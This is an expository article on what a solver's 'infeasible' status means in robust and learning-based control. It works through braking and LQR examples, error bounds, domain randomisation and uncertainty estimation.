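# Infeasibility as a safety signal in learned controllers: what "no solution" tells an operator

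## What it means when a controller reports no solution

A controller is a program or device, such as a thermostat, a cruise control or the software that keeps a walking robot upright, that turns measurements of a physical system (the "plant") into commands for that system. Some controllers find their commands by solving an optimisation problem in which safety is expressed as a set of conditions that any answer must meet. When no answer meets them, the solver, the software that works on the problem, returns the status "infeasible" instead of a command, and an operator or a second piece of software has to interpret it. If the controller also relies on a model of the plant learned from data, the status reflects the plant, the model and how the engineers wrote the problem, without distinguishing between them.

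### The parts of the problem

The state of a plant is the list of numbers describing it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is whatever the controller can set, such as brake force. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the plant's behaviour as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, meaning that the next state depends on the present state $x_k$, the action $u_k$ and a disturbance $w_k$, such as a gust of wind. Constraints are inequalities $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ on states and actions, such as keeping the car clear of the wall and the motor's torque within its limit. The cost $J$ is a single number for everything the engineers want less of, such as time, fuel or tracking error. The solver looks for the lowest-cost choice that meets the constraints. A problem is feasible if at least one choice meets all its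 constraints, and infeasible otherwise.

Engineers rarely know the function $f$ exactly, so they run the plant, record what happens and fit a model. The single best fit is the nominal model. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) fits models to plants of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$. It estimates the matrices $A$ and $B$ by least squares, then uses a statistical argument to find two numbers, $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$, that limit the errors in those estimates with a stated probability. These limits are the error bound. All the models within them form the uncertainty set, and a cautious controller has to work for every model in it. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the set changes as new data arrives, and the constraints have to hold for every model in the current set.

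By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity, which keeps the arithmetic consistent. Each constraint an engineer adds can only remove choices, so the minimum cost either stays the same or rises. When no choices remain, the minimum must be at least as large as every number, so it must be infinite. "This problem is infeasible" and "this problem has infinite cost" therefore mean the same thing, provided that every permitted choice has a finite cost. Dean and colleagues use this convention in a design method that tries different values of one number between 0 and 1 and solves a constrained problem for each. A value with no solution gets infinite cost and drops out of the search. If every value drops out, the method produces no controller.

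### Design and operation

A solver can report "infeasible" during design or during operation. In design, engineers solve one problem before the plant runs to find the whole controller. Once the plant is running, the controller solves a new problem at every step to find its next action or next few actions.

At design time, a report of "no solution" is mostly good news, because the alternative can be a controller that fails without warning. Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable system with three state variables and repeated the learning procedure 100 times. After 60 short recorded runs per attempt, a controller designed for the nominal model alone stabilised the true system in roughly 80 of the 100 cases. In the others, the computation finished normally and gave no sign of a problem. Robust synthesis, which designs one controller to work for every model in the uncertainty set, returns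 "infeasible" when the model errors are too large for it to handle. The engineers can then collect more data or look for a tighter error bound before running anything on the real system. They generally can't tell in advance whether synthesis will find a solution. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that whether a robust safety problem has a solution depends on the range of conditions it must cover, and that nobody knows beforehand which ranges are feasible.

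Infeasibility is much harder to handle during operation, because the plant is moving and the next command may be due in a tenth of a second. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, states that if the problem becomes infeasible at some instant, the controller is undefined from that instant and the safety argument no longer holds. A hard safety constraint does not help if the problem later has no solution.

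Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard method of this step-by-step kind. At each step the controller predicts the plant's behaviour a short way ahead and chooses the sequence of actions that minimises an objective function while keeping the prediction within the constraints. It applies only the first action, then measures the state and plans again. Each problem starts from a new state, so its feasibility depends on that state as well as on the formulas. *Model Predictive Control using MATLAB* (2023), a tutorial, calls the problem feasible at a state if at least one permitted sequence of actions starts there. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) calls the set of all such states the "set of feasible initial conditions". If the state is outside that set, MPC by itself gives the controller no action to apply.

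A safety filter checks the actions of another controller, often a neural network, and changes or replaces any action it cannot prove safe. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, describe three ways to build the check. Reachability analysis computes in advance which states allow the plant to stay safe, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that is non-negative in the safe region, and its permitted rate of decrease limits the action at each instant. A predictive safety filter solves an MPC-like problem that minimises the distance from the learned controller's proposed action. Jun and Joa tested predictive filters in a simulated car park. In the two episodes they illustrate, the unfiltered car had collided after about five seconds. Their own filter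 had no collisions in 100 scenarios and, at the longer of two planning horizons, reached a parking goal in 99. A simpler filter that followed only the learned controller's preferred manoeuvre reached no goal in any of the 50 scenarios where a wall blocked that manoeuvre. In the illustrated one, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there, because standing still was a solution to the filter's optimisation problem. All such filters also inherit the weaknesses of their models. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail and put the system at risk.

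### A car with uncertain brakes

Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint now but lead to a violation whatever the controller does next. For example, a body moving towards a wall may be too close to stop in time. At speed $v$ and with a maximum deceleration $u_{\max}$, it needs a distance of at least $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ to stop. Kim uses this as the condition for a state from which the body can still avoid the wall.

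For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Engineers have learned from earlier braking data that full braking gives a deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², and this range is the uncertainty set. The controller chooses only how hard to brake. It minimizes the worst-case time to a standstill, under the constraint that the car must stop before the obstacle for every deceleration in the range. Ignoring reaction delays, the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop at the lowest deceleration.

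With 30 m left, the problem is infeasible and its cost is infinite. But if this car can brake at 7.5 m/s², it stops in 26.7 m, with more than three metres to spare. With 36 m left, the problem is feasible and its cost is 3.3 seconds. If the road is wet, though, and full braking gives only 5 m/s², a value outside the set, the car needs 40 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

| | The real car can still stop | The real car can't stop |
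|---|---|---|
| **Solver returns a solution** | 36 m left, brakes give 7.5 m/s²: needs 26.7 m | 36 m left, wet road gives 5 m/s²: needs 40 m |
| **Solver reports "infeasible"** | 30 m left, brakes give 7.5 m/s²: needs 26.7 m | 30 m left, brakes give 6.2 m/s²: needs 32.3 m |

In the lower row, a deceleration of 6.67 m/s² is just enough to stop within 30 m. *Infeasible and Critically Feasible Optimal Control* (2024) studies this sort of threshold, the smallest limit on the control at which a problem still has a solution. Two thirds of the learned range lies above the threshold, so the problem is infeasible only because of the other third. If more tests narrowed the range to between 7 and 8 m/s², the worst-case distance would drop to 28.6 m and the problem would become feasible, with the same car at the same spot. At 24 m, the solver returns the same infeasible status as it did at 30 m with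 the original range, but there even the strongest brakes in that range are too weak, since they need 25 m.

Even when a controller solves again at every step, it can detect infeasibility too late to prevent a crash. On the wet road, the controller brakes fully from 36 m out and keeps re-solving with the measured position and speed. The car slows more gradually than any model in the set predicts. After 16 m, or about 0.9 seconds, it is still moving at 15.5 m/s with 20 m left, and the solver returns "infeasible" from then on. That status is correct, but the crash was already unavoidable when the solver returned its first solution.

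### Other ways into the wrong cells

A solver may report "infeasible" while a safe action exists because the error bound is wide, or because an engineer has required more than safety. If a comfort rule caps the car's deceleration at 4 m/s², the problem is infeasible at any distance below 50 m, although the weakest brakes in the range could stop the car in 33.3 m. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) notes that combining safety constraints with other design requirements can make a problem infeasible in practice, and suggests that learning the constraints themselves may make this more likely.

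A controller can also report "no solution" because of the mathematical form of the constraint. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) separates intrinsic infeasibility, where no controller can keep the plant in the chosen safe set, from representational infeasibility, where some controller can but the chosen barrier function or its tuning makes the problem appear infeasible. In the paper's example, a one-dimensional system can stay inside an interval indefinitely, and for one value of a tuning constant the barrier condition has a solution everywhere in the interval. Halving that constant leaves the condition with no solution at some states well inside the interval. Kim describes a similar effect in route planning, where an over-cautious barrier condition can lead a planner to report "no solution" although a collision-free path exists.

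"False infeasibility" means that a solver mistakenly reports "no solution" for a problem that has one. None of these cases fits that definition. At 30 m, the solver correctly reported that the problem it received has no solution, even though the car can stop.

The opposite error, finding a solution when the plant is unsafe, also has more than one cause. One is an error bound that no longer holds, as happened on the wet road. Lin and colleagues add another: a barrier condition can be feasible at a state already outside the safe set, so feasibility alone doesn't establish that the plant is safe now.

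### What each answer proves

Both answers can come with a proof, but the proofs concern different things. A finite-cost certificate is a proof about the plant. The engineers pose the problem so that every feasible choice keeps every model in the uncertainty set stable or within its limits. A finite optimal cost shows that such a choice exists, and if the plant is in the set, the choice also works for the plant. At 36 m, the finite cost of 3.3 seconds is such a certificate. It holds for any car whose brakes slow it at between 6 and 8 m/s², but it guarantees nothing on the wet road.

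An infeasibility certificate is a set of multipliers, one for each constraint, that proves the constraints contradict each other. For the car at 30 m, let $s$ be the stopping distance of the car with the weakest allowed brakes. The model requires $33.3 - s \le 0$ and the obstacle requires $s - 30 \le 0$. Multiplying each inequality by one and adding them gives $3.3 \le 0$, which is false, so no value of $s$ satisfies both. Larger problems need many multipliers of different sizes, and rounding errors then matter, but the principle is the same. Anyone can check the sum without trusting the solver. But the sum doesn't include the deceleration that this car's brakes actually deliver, so it can't establish that the car will crash.

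A valid solution is safe if the plant lies in the uncertainty set and the constraints express what safety requires. A report of no solution means only that the solver has found no single choice that is safe for every model in the set. A valid infeasibility certificate proves that no such choice exists, so every possible choice violates a constraint for at least one model in the set. The plant need not be that model, so even a certificate doesn't prove that every choice is unsafe for the plant.

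The first implication also means that when no safe action is left, the controller will report no solution, as long as the implication's assumptions hold and the solver makes no errors. This is why engineers treat infeasibility as a warning. But the controller may also report no solution in any number of safe states. And if the assumptions fail, as on the wet road, it can find a solution even when no safe action exists.

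## Posing a design problem whose finite cost proves stability

A finite cost proves that the plant is stable only if engineers build the uncertainty set into the design problem. Dean and colleagues did this for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard test case in control theory. The plant follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, and the cost is the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight large states and large actions. When $A$ and $B$ are known, a textbook formula gives the best controller, $u_t = Kx_t$, where $K$ is a fixed gain matrix. Engineers can also apply the formula to estimates of $A$ and $B$, but the resulting controller may not stabilise the plant.

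Their method is called Coarse-ID control, where "ID" means identification, or fitting a model to data. Engineers drive the plant with random inputs to get the least-squares estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ and the error limits $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$, then pass all four to robust synthesis.

### Designing the response instead of the gain

Dean and colleagues point out that choosing $K$ directly to minimise the worst cost over the uncertainty set belongs to a class of problems that theorists have shown to be computationally intractable. Even with a known model, the state after $k$ steps depends on powers of $A + BK$, so conditions on the state are not convex in $K$. A useful "no solution" needs a convex problem, for which a good solver can either find the best answer or prove that there is none. If the problem is not convex, a failed search may only mean that the search began in the wrong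 place.

System level synthesis, a framework developed by Wang, Matni and Doyle, gets one by changing the unknowns. Suppose that a single disturbance hits the plant and the controller reacts. Let $\Phi_x(k)$ describe the state $k$ steps later and $\Phi_u(k)$ the action. These are the closed-loop responses, and on the nominal model they must satisfy

$$\Phi_x(1) = I, \qquad \Phi_x(k+1) = \hat A\,\Phi_x(k) + \hat B\,\Phi_u(k).$$

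Any pair of responses that satisfies these equations and dies away over time is produced by the controller $K = \Phi_u\Phi_x^{-1}$, which may use past states as well as the present one. The equations are linear in the responses and the LQR cost is convex in them, so the nominal design problem is convex.

### Why a loop gain below 1 keeps the plant stable

Write the model errors as $\Delta_A = A - \hat A$ and $\Delta_B = B - \hat B$. The plant then obeys

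$$x_{t+1} = \hat A x_t + \hat B u_t + w_t + d_t, \qquad d_t = \Delta_A x_t + \Delta_B u_t.$$

It behaves like the nominal model with an extra disturbance $d$, which comes from the plant's own states and actions. Let $v = w + d$ be the total disturbance. The nominal closed loop turns $v$ into states $\Phi_x v$ and actions $\Phi_u v$, and the model errors turn those back into $d$. So $d = Gv$, where $G = \Delta_A\Phi_x + \Delta_B\Phi_u$, and therefore

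$$v = w + Gv = w + Gw + G^2w + \dots$$

Each term is the disturbance after one more trip round the loop. The loop gain $g$, which control engineers call the $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ norm of $G$, is the largest factor by which $G$ can enlarge a signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its sum of squares. The total disturbance is at most $1 + g + g^2 + \dots$ times as large as $w$. If $g$ is below 1, the series adds up to $1/(1-g)$, so the total disturbance is limited. Because the nominal loop is stable, the states and actions are then limited too, and the controller also stabilises the real plant. If $g$ is 1 or more, this argument doesn't establish whether the controller stabilises the real plant.

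The same factor limits the cost. Let $J$ be the square root of the average quadratic cost. Then

$$J(\text{plant}, K) \;\le\; \frac{J(\text{nominal model}, K)}{1-g}.$$

For the average quadratic cost itself, the factor is $1/(1-g)^2$.

Engineers don't know $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, so they can't calculate $g$. Dean and colleagues replace it with a quantity $H$ calculated from the two error limits and the responses. If the limits hold, $H$ is never smaller than $g$, so a controller with $H$ below 1 stabilises every model in the uncertainty set.

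### The search over gamma

The aim is now to minimise $J(\text{nominal model}, K)/(1 - H)$. This fraction is not convex, but it separates into two layers:

$$\min_{\gamma \in [0,1)} \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \; \min_{\Phi_x,\,\Phi_u} \left\{\, J(\text{nominal model}, K) \;:\; \text{response equations hold},\; H \le \gamma \,\right\}.$$

For a fixed $\gamma$, the inner problem is convex. The outer problem has one unknown, $\gamma$, so a line search can solve it. If no responses satisfy $H \le \gamma$, the cost at that $\gamma$ counts as infinite. Lowering $\gamma$ tightens the constraint, so if one value is infeasible, all smaller values are too.

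A finite cost at any $\gamma$ certifies stability, because it comes with responses for which $H$ is below 1. The design doesn't have to be optimal, so a solver that stops early with a feasible but high-cost design has still found a stabilising controller.

Here, "no solution" means only that no controller passes the loop-gain test. The test uses only the size of the model errors. Dean and colleagues note that it ignores that these errors are constant over time, so it also guards against a plant that changes from one time step to the next. A controller could therefore fail the test even if it stabilises every fixed model in the uncertainty set.

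They also prove that a solution exists when the errors are small enough. Roughly, the condition is that the loop gain, calculated with the optimal controller on the true plant, stays below 0.41. Engineers can't check this beforehand, because it depends on the plant they are trying to learn.

### One state, worked by hand

Suppose a plant has a single state that evolves as $x_{t+1} = 1.01x_t + u_t + w_t$. Without control, the state grows by 1% a step. The engineers know the effect of the input exactly, but they estimate the growth factor as 0.9, so they think the plant is stable. The state weight is 0.001, the input weight is 1 and the disturbance $w_t$ has variance 1. The controller is $u_t = -kx_t$.

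The LQR formula applied to the estimate gives $k \approx 0.0046$. This gain is close to zero because the cost function penalizes control heavily and the model predicts that disturbances will die away by themselves. The predicted cost $J$ is 0.07, and nothing in the calculation shows that the real plant is unstable under this gain. The real plant's growth factor is $1.01 - 0.0046 = 1.0054$, so its state grows by about 0.5% a step and doubles in about 129 steps, and its long-run cost is infinite.

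Now suppose that the engineers know that their estimate is within 0.15 of the truth. On the nominal model, a unit disturbance leaves a trail $1, (0.9-k), (0.9-k)^2, \dots$, whose absolute values add up to $1/(1-|0.9-k|)$. The loop-gain test is therefore

$$H = \frac{0.15}{1 - |0.9 - k|} < 1,$$

which requires $k$ to be above 0.05 (and below 1.75). The nominal gain fails, with $H \approx 1.43$. Every gain that passes stabilises the real plant, which needs only $k > 0.01$. The test isn't overcautious in this one-state case. The uncertainty set runs from 0.75 to 1.05, and a plant with a growth factor of 1.05 really does need a gain above 0.05.

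Searching over $\gamma$ gives $\gamma \approx 0.52$ and $k \approx 0.19$. The table compares the resulting design with the nominal design and one that fixes $\gamma$ at 0.999 and minimises only the nominal cost.

| Design | Gain $k$ | $J$ on the real plant (1.01) | $J$ if the plant were 1.05 | Guaranteed limit on $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0046 | infinite | infinite | none |
| Robust, $\gamma$ searched | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
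| Robust, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.0502 | 0.21 | 3.4 | about 112 |

The best gain for the real plant is 0.042, with a cost of 0.21. The robust problem excludes that gain because it would fail at 1.05.

For an infeasible case, let the error bound be 0.7 and let the hardware limit the gain to 0.5. The test now requires $|0.9 - k| < 0.3$, so $k$ must be between 0.6 and 1.2. At the largest permitted gain, $H$ is $0.7/0.6 \approx 1.17$, so every inner problem is empty and the design is infeasible. But a gain of 0.5 would stabilise the real plant, giving it a factor of 0.51, so disturbances would shrink by almost half at every step. The report of no solution is still correct, because the uncertainty set includes plants up to 1.6 and a gain of 0.5 can't stabilise those above 1.5.

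The result also depends on what kind of controller the problem allows. If the controller also uses the previous state, with $u_t = -0.5x_t - 0.2x_{t-1}$, $H$ drops to about 0.98 and the design becomes feasible with the same data and error bound. Neither coefficient exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, though the combined action can be larger than before. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives further examples where controllers with memory are better than fixed gains at stabilising several systems at once.

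### The three-state experiment

Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable chain of three weakly linked states. Each state has its own input and a growth factor of 1.01, and the weights are the same as in the one-state example. Without control, the fastest-growing pattern in the chain expands by about 2.4% a step. They varied the number of rollouts, each a six-step recorded run from rest with random inputs.

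After 60 rollouts, the nominal design still failed silently in about a fifth of the repetitions. A failed robust synthesis returns "infeasible", "alerting the user by default that the uncertainties are too high", so the user gets the warning without running a separate check. With a nominal controller, an engineer has to think of running the loop-gain test afterwards. That test would have exposed the problem in the one-state example.

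The full problem has infinitely many unknowns, so the experiments used two finite versions. One keeps only the first 32 steps of each response, and longer responses brought no visible improvement. The other is restricted to a single fixed gain, which makes it simpler to solve, but it performs slightly worse. Dean and colleagues derived both as upper bounds on the original cost and designed them to keep the stability guarantee. Either version can exclude a design that is feasible in the original problem.

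When the nominal controller worked, it often had a lower control cost than the controllers from the robust method that gives this warning. Much of this gap came from the search over $\gamma$. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ at 0.999 and minimised only the nominal cost, the resulting controllers performed nearly ten times better than those from the full search. They don't yet know whether this holds for other systems, and they haven't proved how performance improves with data for this variant.

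The one-state table suggests a reason. The full search minimises a guaranteed limit on the cost, so it leaves a large margin against plants that may not exist. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, the design keeps just enough margin for stability and gives up the rest for better performance. The guaranteed limit then becomes useless (112 in the example), and a plant at the edge of the uncertainty set would perform badly, but the proof of stability still holds because it needs only $\gamma < 1$. For an engineer who mainly wants the warning, one solve at 0.999 is enough in practice, because any design that is feasible at a smaller $\gamma$ is also feasible there.

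All of this depends on including the error bound in the constraints. Some newer methods skip the model and calculate a gain directly from recorded data with a similar kind of optimisation. *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024) proves that the gain from one such method can be arbitrarily far from the optimal one even when the noise is arbitrarily small. A version with an added penalty meant to make it robust can also be arbitrarily far off as the amount of data goes to infinity. These results show that an operator can learn very little about the plant from a solved problem with a finite cost, although they concern distance from the optimum and don't show that the plant becomes unstable.

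### Adding limits on states and actions

A stable plant can still swing a long way before it settles. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) extended the design so that a feasible solution also proves that states and actions stay within fixed limits.

Suppose that each entry of the disturbance is at most $\sigma_w$ in size, and that one of the limits is $f^\top x_k \le b$. The worst disturbance pushes every entry in the harmful direction at every step. Its effect is $\sigma_w$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $f^\top\Phi_x$, so the worst case has an exact formula that is convex in the responses. Model error again acts as an extra disturbance. A second number, $\tau$, limits its peak size in the way that $\gamma$ limits its effect on the cost. The constraint becomes

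$$f^\top\Phi_x(k{+}1)\,x_0 \;+\; \sigma_w S_k \;+\; \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\max(\sigma_w, \|x_0\|_\infty)\, S_{k+1} \;\le\; b,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state, $\|x_0\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in size, and $S_k$ is the sum of absolute values over the first $k$ steps of the response. The first two terms are what a perfect model would require. The third is the allowance for model error, and it grows quickly as $\tau$ approaches 1.

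The paper proves that any feasible solution with $\gamma$ and $\tau$ below 1 stabilises the true plant and satisfies all the limits. The starting state is part of the constraint, so the same plant with the same data can have a feasible design from one state and none from another. A single solve covers all future time, so no later problem can turn out infeasible.

A common alternative in model predictive control calculates the largest possible disturbance from model error using the largest states and actions that the limits allow. As Dean and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper, loosening the limits therefore enlarges the assumed disturbance. Their own allowance for model error doesn't depend on the limits, but it grows with the starting state.

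The design also allows engineers to collect data safely. The controller adds bounded random noise to its actions so that the plant moves enough for engineers to learn from it. The synthesis treats this noise as part of the disturbance, so if the problem is feasible with a rough initial model, the plant stays within its limits during the experiment. The design needs an initial model with an error bound because no method can guarantee safety for a completely unknown plant.

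The paper's example is a double integrator, a plant whose input changes a velocity, which in turn changes a position. Both states had to stay between −8 and 8 and the input between −4 and 4, with disturbances of up to 0.1. Starting from models with errors of 0.1, the researchers found safe controllers that could also add random inputs of up to 0.5. With errors of 0.001 and no random input, designs were feasible from starting states closer to the limits. Tighter limits on the state reduced how much random input a feasible design could include, so a stricter safety requirement also slows learning.

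The researchers also calculated how much performance is lost by allowing for model error. They found the best controller for the true plant under tightened limits and compared its cost with the cost under the original limits. For errors of 0.05 or more, no controller met the tightened limits. For errors of 0.03 or less, the extra cost was close to zero. There was hardly any range of errors in which the design was feasible but had a much higher cost.

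This suggests that a modest amount of extra data can turn an infeasible design into a nearly optimal one. But the calculation uses the true dynamics, which an operator doesn't have, and its limits are stricter than those in the actual design problem. The safe-learning controllers in the same paper were feasible with errors of 0.1, so 0.05 isn't the error at which an operator's own solver would start to report "infeasible".

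### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers more often handle model error with domain randomisation, training one controller on many simulated plants with randomly drawn parameters to minimise its average cost. The method runs easily on graphics processors and extends to nonlinear plants, where robust synthesis becomes very hard. It raises the question of what happens to the infeasibility warning when an average replaces the worst case.

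Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared nominal, robust and domain-randomised design on the same three-state system, with 500 random repetitions. Robust control and domain randomisation, which both account for uncertainty, stabilised the system with fewer experiments than nominal design needed. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched nominal design. The paper proves that the excess cost of robust control falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ experiments, whereas the earlier analysis by Dean and colleagues gave $1/\sqrt{N}$. It also proves that robust control can have an advantage with little data, but for domain randomisation this advantage appeared only in the experiments.

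One of the paper's examples is close to the one-state plant above. The true growth factor is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. The nominal gain is 0.0424, which fails to stabilise the plant, so an error of 0.04 is enough to cause a silent failure.

In theory, domain randomisation keeps the warning of infeasibility. As Fujinami and colleagues note, a controller's average cost is infinite if it leaves more than a negligible share of the possible plants unstable. If every controller does this, the minimum is infinite, as in robust synthesis. In practice, nobody can calculate the exact average, so the paper's algorithm draws a finite number of plants, starts from the nominal controller, and improves it step by step. Plants that the current controller doesn't stabilise have no usable cost gradient, so the algorithm leaves them out of that step. The sum it uses is therefore always finite, and the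 algorithm returns its last controller without checking that it stabilises all the sampled plants.

In the earlier infeasible one-state design, growth factors ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 and the gain could be at most 0.5. An algorithm of this kind would still return a permitted gain. Even a gain of 0.5 would fail to stabilize sampled plants with growth factors above 1.5, about 7% of the range, and the algorithm wouldn't report this. That gain would stabilize the real plant, whose growth factor is 1.01, so dropping the warning also removes a false alarm. But the user can't tell this case from one in which the real plant is among the 7%. Counting the unstable samples at the end would restore part of the warning with almost no extra computation.

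In most later work, the warning comes at the start of the procedure. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, first shrink all the sampled plants until even a gain of zero is stable, then gradually restore them to full size while improving the controller. If the procedure reaches full size, the controller stabilises every sampled plant. The paper proves that this happens when the plants are extremely similar. In the experiments, differences between the plants prevented convergence only when no single gain could stabilise them all. A run that never reaches full size is therefore a warning that such a gain may not exist, but not a proof, because a badly chosen step size could also stall the run.

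Two papers from 2026 assume that a single gain can stabilise every possible plant. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) needs such a gain to start from and draws new plants at every step. It must draw enough of them, because a step based on too few can move the gain out of the stabilising region. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) chooses each step small enough to keep all the sampled plants stable. Neither method can report that no gain stabilises every plant, and an engineer would find that out earlier, while failing to find a gain to start from.

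Stabilising every sampled plant also doesn't guarantee stability for plants that weren't sampled. In the one-state example with an error bound of 0.15, the largest of ten growth factors drawn evenly between 0.75 and 1.05 is typically about 1.02. A gain of 0.03 would stabilise all ten, but the state of a plant with a growth factor of 1.04 would still grow by 1% a step.

*Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) closes these gaps by minimising the average cost over samples while requiring stability over the whole uncertainty set. The usual way to prove stability for a whole set is to find one region of states that shrinks at every step under every model. Modares gives an example with two state variables in which every model in a range is stable without control, as long as the plant does not change, yet no such region exists. The region would also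 have to shrink for a plant that alternated between the two ends of the range, and that plant would be unstable, growing by about 30% every two steps. When Modares divides the range into four parts and allows each its own region, the proof succeeds.

The method works out in advance which gains pass this kind of test. Its conditions are linear in the gain, so a solver can establish whether any gain satisfies them, and it reports no solution if none does. As with the loop-gain test, this result rules out only the kinds of proof that the engineers allowed. With a single region, Modares's example would have failed even though every plant in the range was stable.

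## Setting the error bound on which the guarantee depends

The robust designs in the previous section guarantee stability only if the error bound is true, and the solver's answer does not reveal a false bound. The one-state plant from that section shows how much the guarantee depends on the bound. Its estimated growth factor is 0.9 and its true one is 1.01, so the true error is 0.11. Suppose the hardware limits the gain to 0.5 and the engineers fix $\gamma$ at 0.999.

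| Error bound | Growth factors covered | Solver's answer | Real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 to 1.60 | No solution | A gain of 0.5 would stabilise it |
| 0.15 | 0.75 to 1.05 | Gain of 0.050 | Stable |
| 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.00 | Gain of 0.0046 | Unstable, grows by 0.5% a step |

The previous section covered the two wider bounds. With the narrowest, which understates the error by only 0.01, the solver returns the nominal gain with a finite cost. The proof is correct for every growth factor from 0.8 to 1, but the plant's growth factor is outside that range. Engineers want the narrowest bound that still contains the plant, and every method of finding one relies on assumptions that can fail.

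### Least squares and the bootstrap

For a linear plant with $n$ states and $p$ inputs, Dean and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the input matrix $B$ after $N$ runs is at most

$$\frac{16\,\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\,\log(36/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the random test inputs. The limit for $A$ has a similar form, but it also depends on how strongly the inputs and noise excite the plant's least responsive direction, which engineers can't calculate without knowing the plant. Both limits shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many. According to *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023), no estimation method can beat the square-root rate when the noise is unbounded.

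The constants make this formula nearly useless for design. For the three-state system at 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 119 runs, and the limit on the error in $B$ is then about 11, although $B$ has size 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million runs. A second version of the theorem uses the recorded states and inputs and would give a limit of roughly 0.7 for the same 119 runs. Both versions assume a linear plant, Gaussian noise of known size and independent samples, which here means using only the last step of each run.

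In their experiments, Dean and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap, which estimates the error by simulation. The computer treats the fitted model as the plant, simulates as many runs as the engineers recorded, fits a new model to the simulated data and measures its distance from the original. It does this 2,000 times, and the 95th percentile of those distances becomes the bound. In the three-state experiment, the bound was about twice the true error.

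The bootstrap's 95% confidence level is approximate, and for mission-critical systems Dean and colleagues point to the theoretical bounds instead. The bootstrap also can't detect that the model is the wrong type. All the simulated data comes from the fitted linear model, so if the real plant is nonlinear, the new fits can agree closely and produce a narrow bound around a wrong model. Schoellig and colleagues similarly warn that Bayesian linear regression is overconfident if engineers build the model from the wrong set of functions.

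### Using limits on the noise

If the noise can never exceed a known size, every recorded step rules out some models. Suppose the one-state plant starts at 2 with no input and moves to 2.2, and later starts at 4 with an input of −1 and moves to 2.9. If the noise is at most 0.5, the first step puts the growth factor between 0.85 and 1.35, and the second puts it between 0.85 and 1.10. The uncertainty set is the overlap, 0.85 to 1.10, which contains the true value of 1.01.

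The noise in the first step was 0.18. If the engineers had assumed a limit of 0.15, the two ranges would not overlap, and the empty set would expose the mistake. With an assumed limit of 0.17, the overlap runs from 1.015 to 1.0175. This estimate looks extremely precise but excludes the true value.

This approach, called set membership, can work well when engineers actually know the limit. *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (2023) compares it with a least-squares confidence region on a plant with one state and one input. Least squares gave the smaller region only when the noise was large and the method also used a precise limit on the size of the true parameters, which the paper describes as often unrealistic.

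Other methods need no noise limit. *Sign-Perturbed Sums* (2018) points out that textbook confidence regions are only heuristic for finite data, and offers regions with an exact probability of containing the true model. For each candidate model, the method calculates what the noise must have been. If the candidate is the true model and the noise is symmetric around zero, randomly flipping the signs of those values gives sequences that were just as likely. The method rejects a candidate if its original sequence fits the data worse than nearly all the flipped ones. *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (2026) proves exact coverage for some nonlinear models too. Engineers still have to supply a model of the right form.

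### Gaussian processes and their measured failures

A Gaussian process fits a flexible curve to data and gives a best guess $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at every input. The error bound is the band $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$. Its shape depends on the kernel, a function that sets how closely the curve's values at two inputs are related, and on the kernel's length-scale, roughly the distance over which the curve can change noticeably. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves that the band contains the whole true function with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

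$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K+\bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}.$$

Here $R$ bounds the noise, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of data points, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the model's assumed noise variance. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness relative to the kernel.

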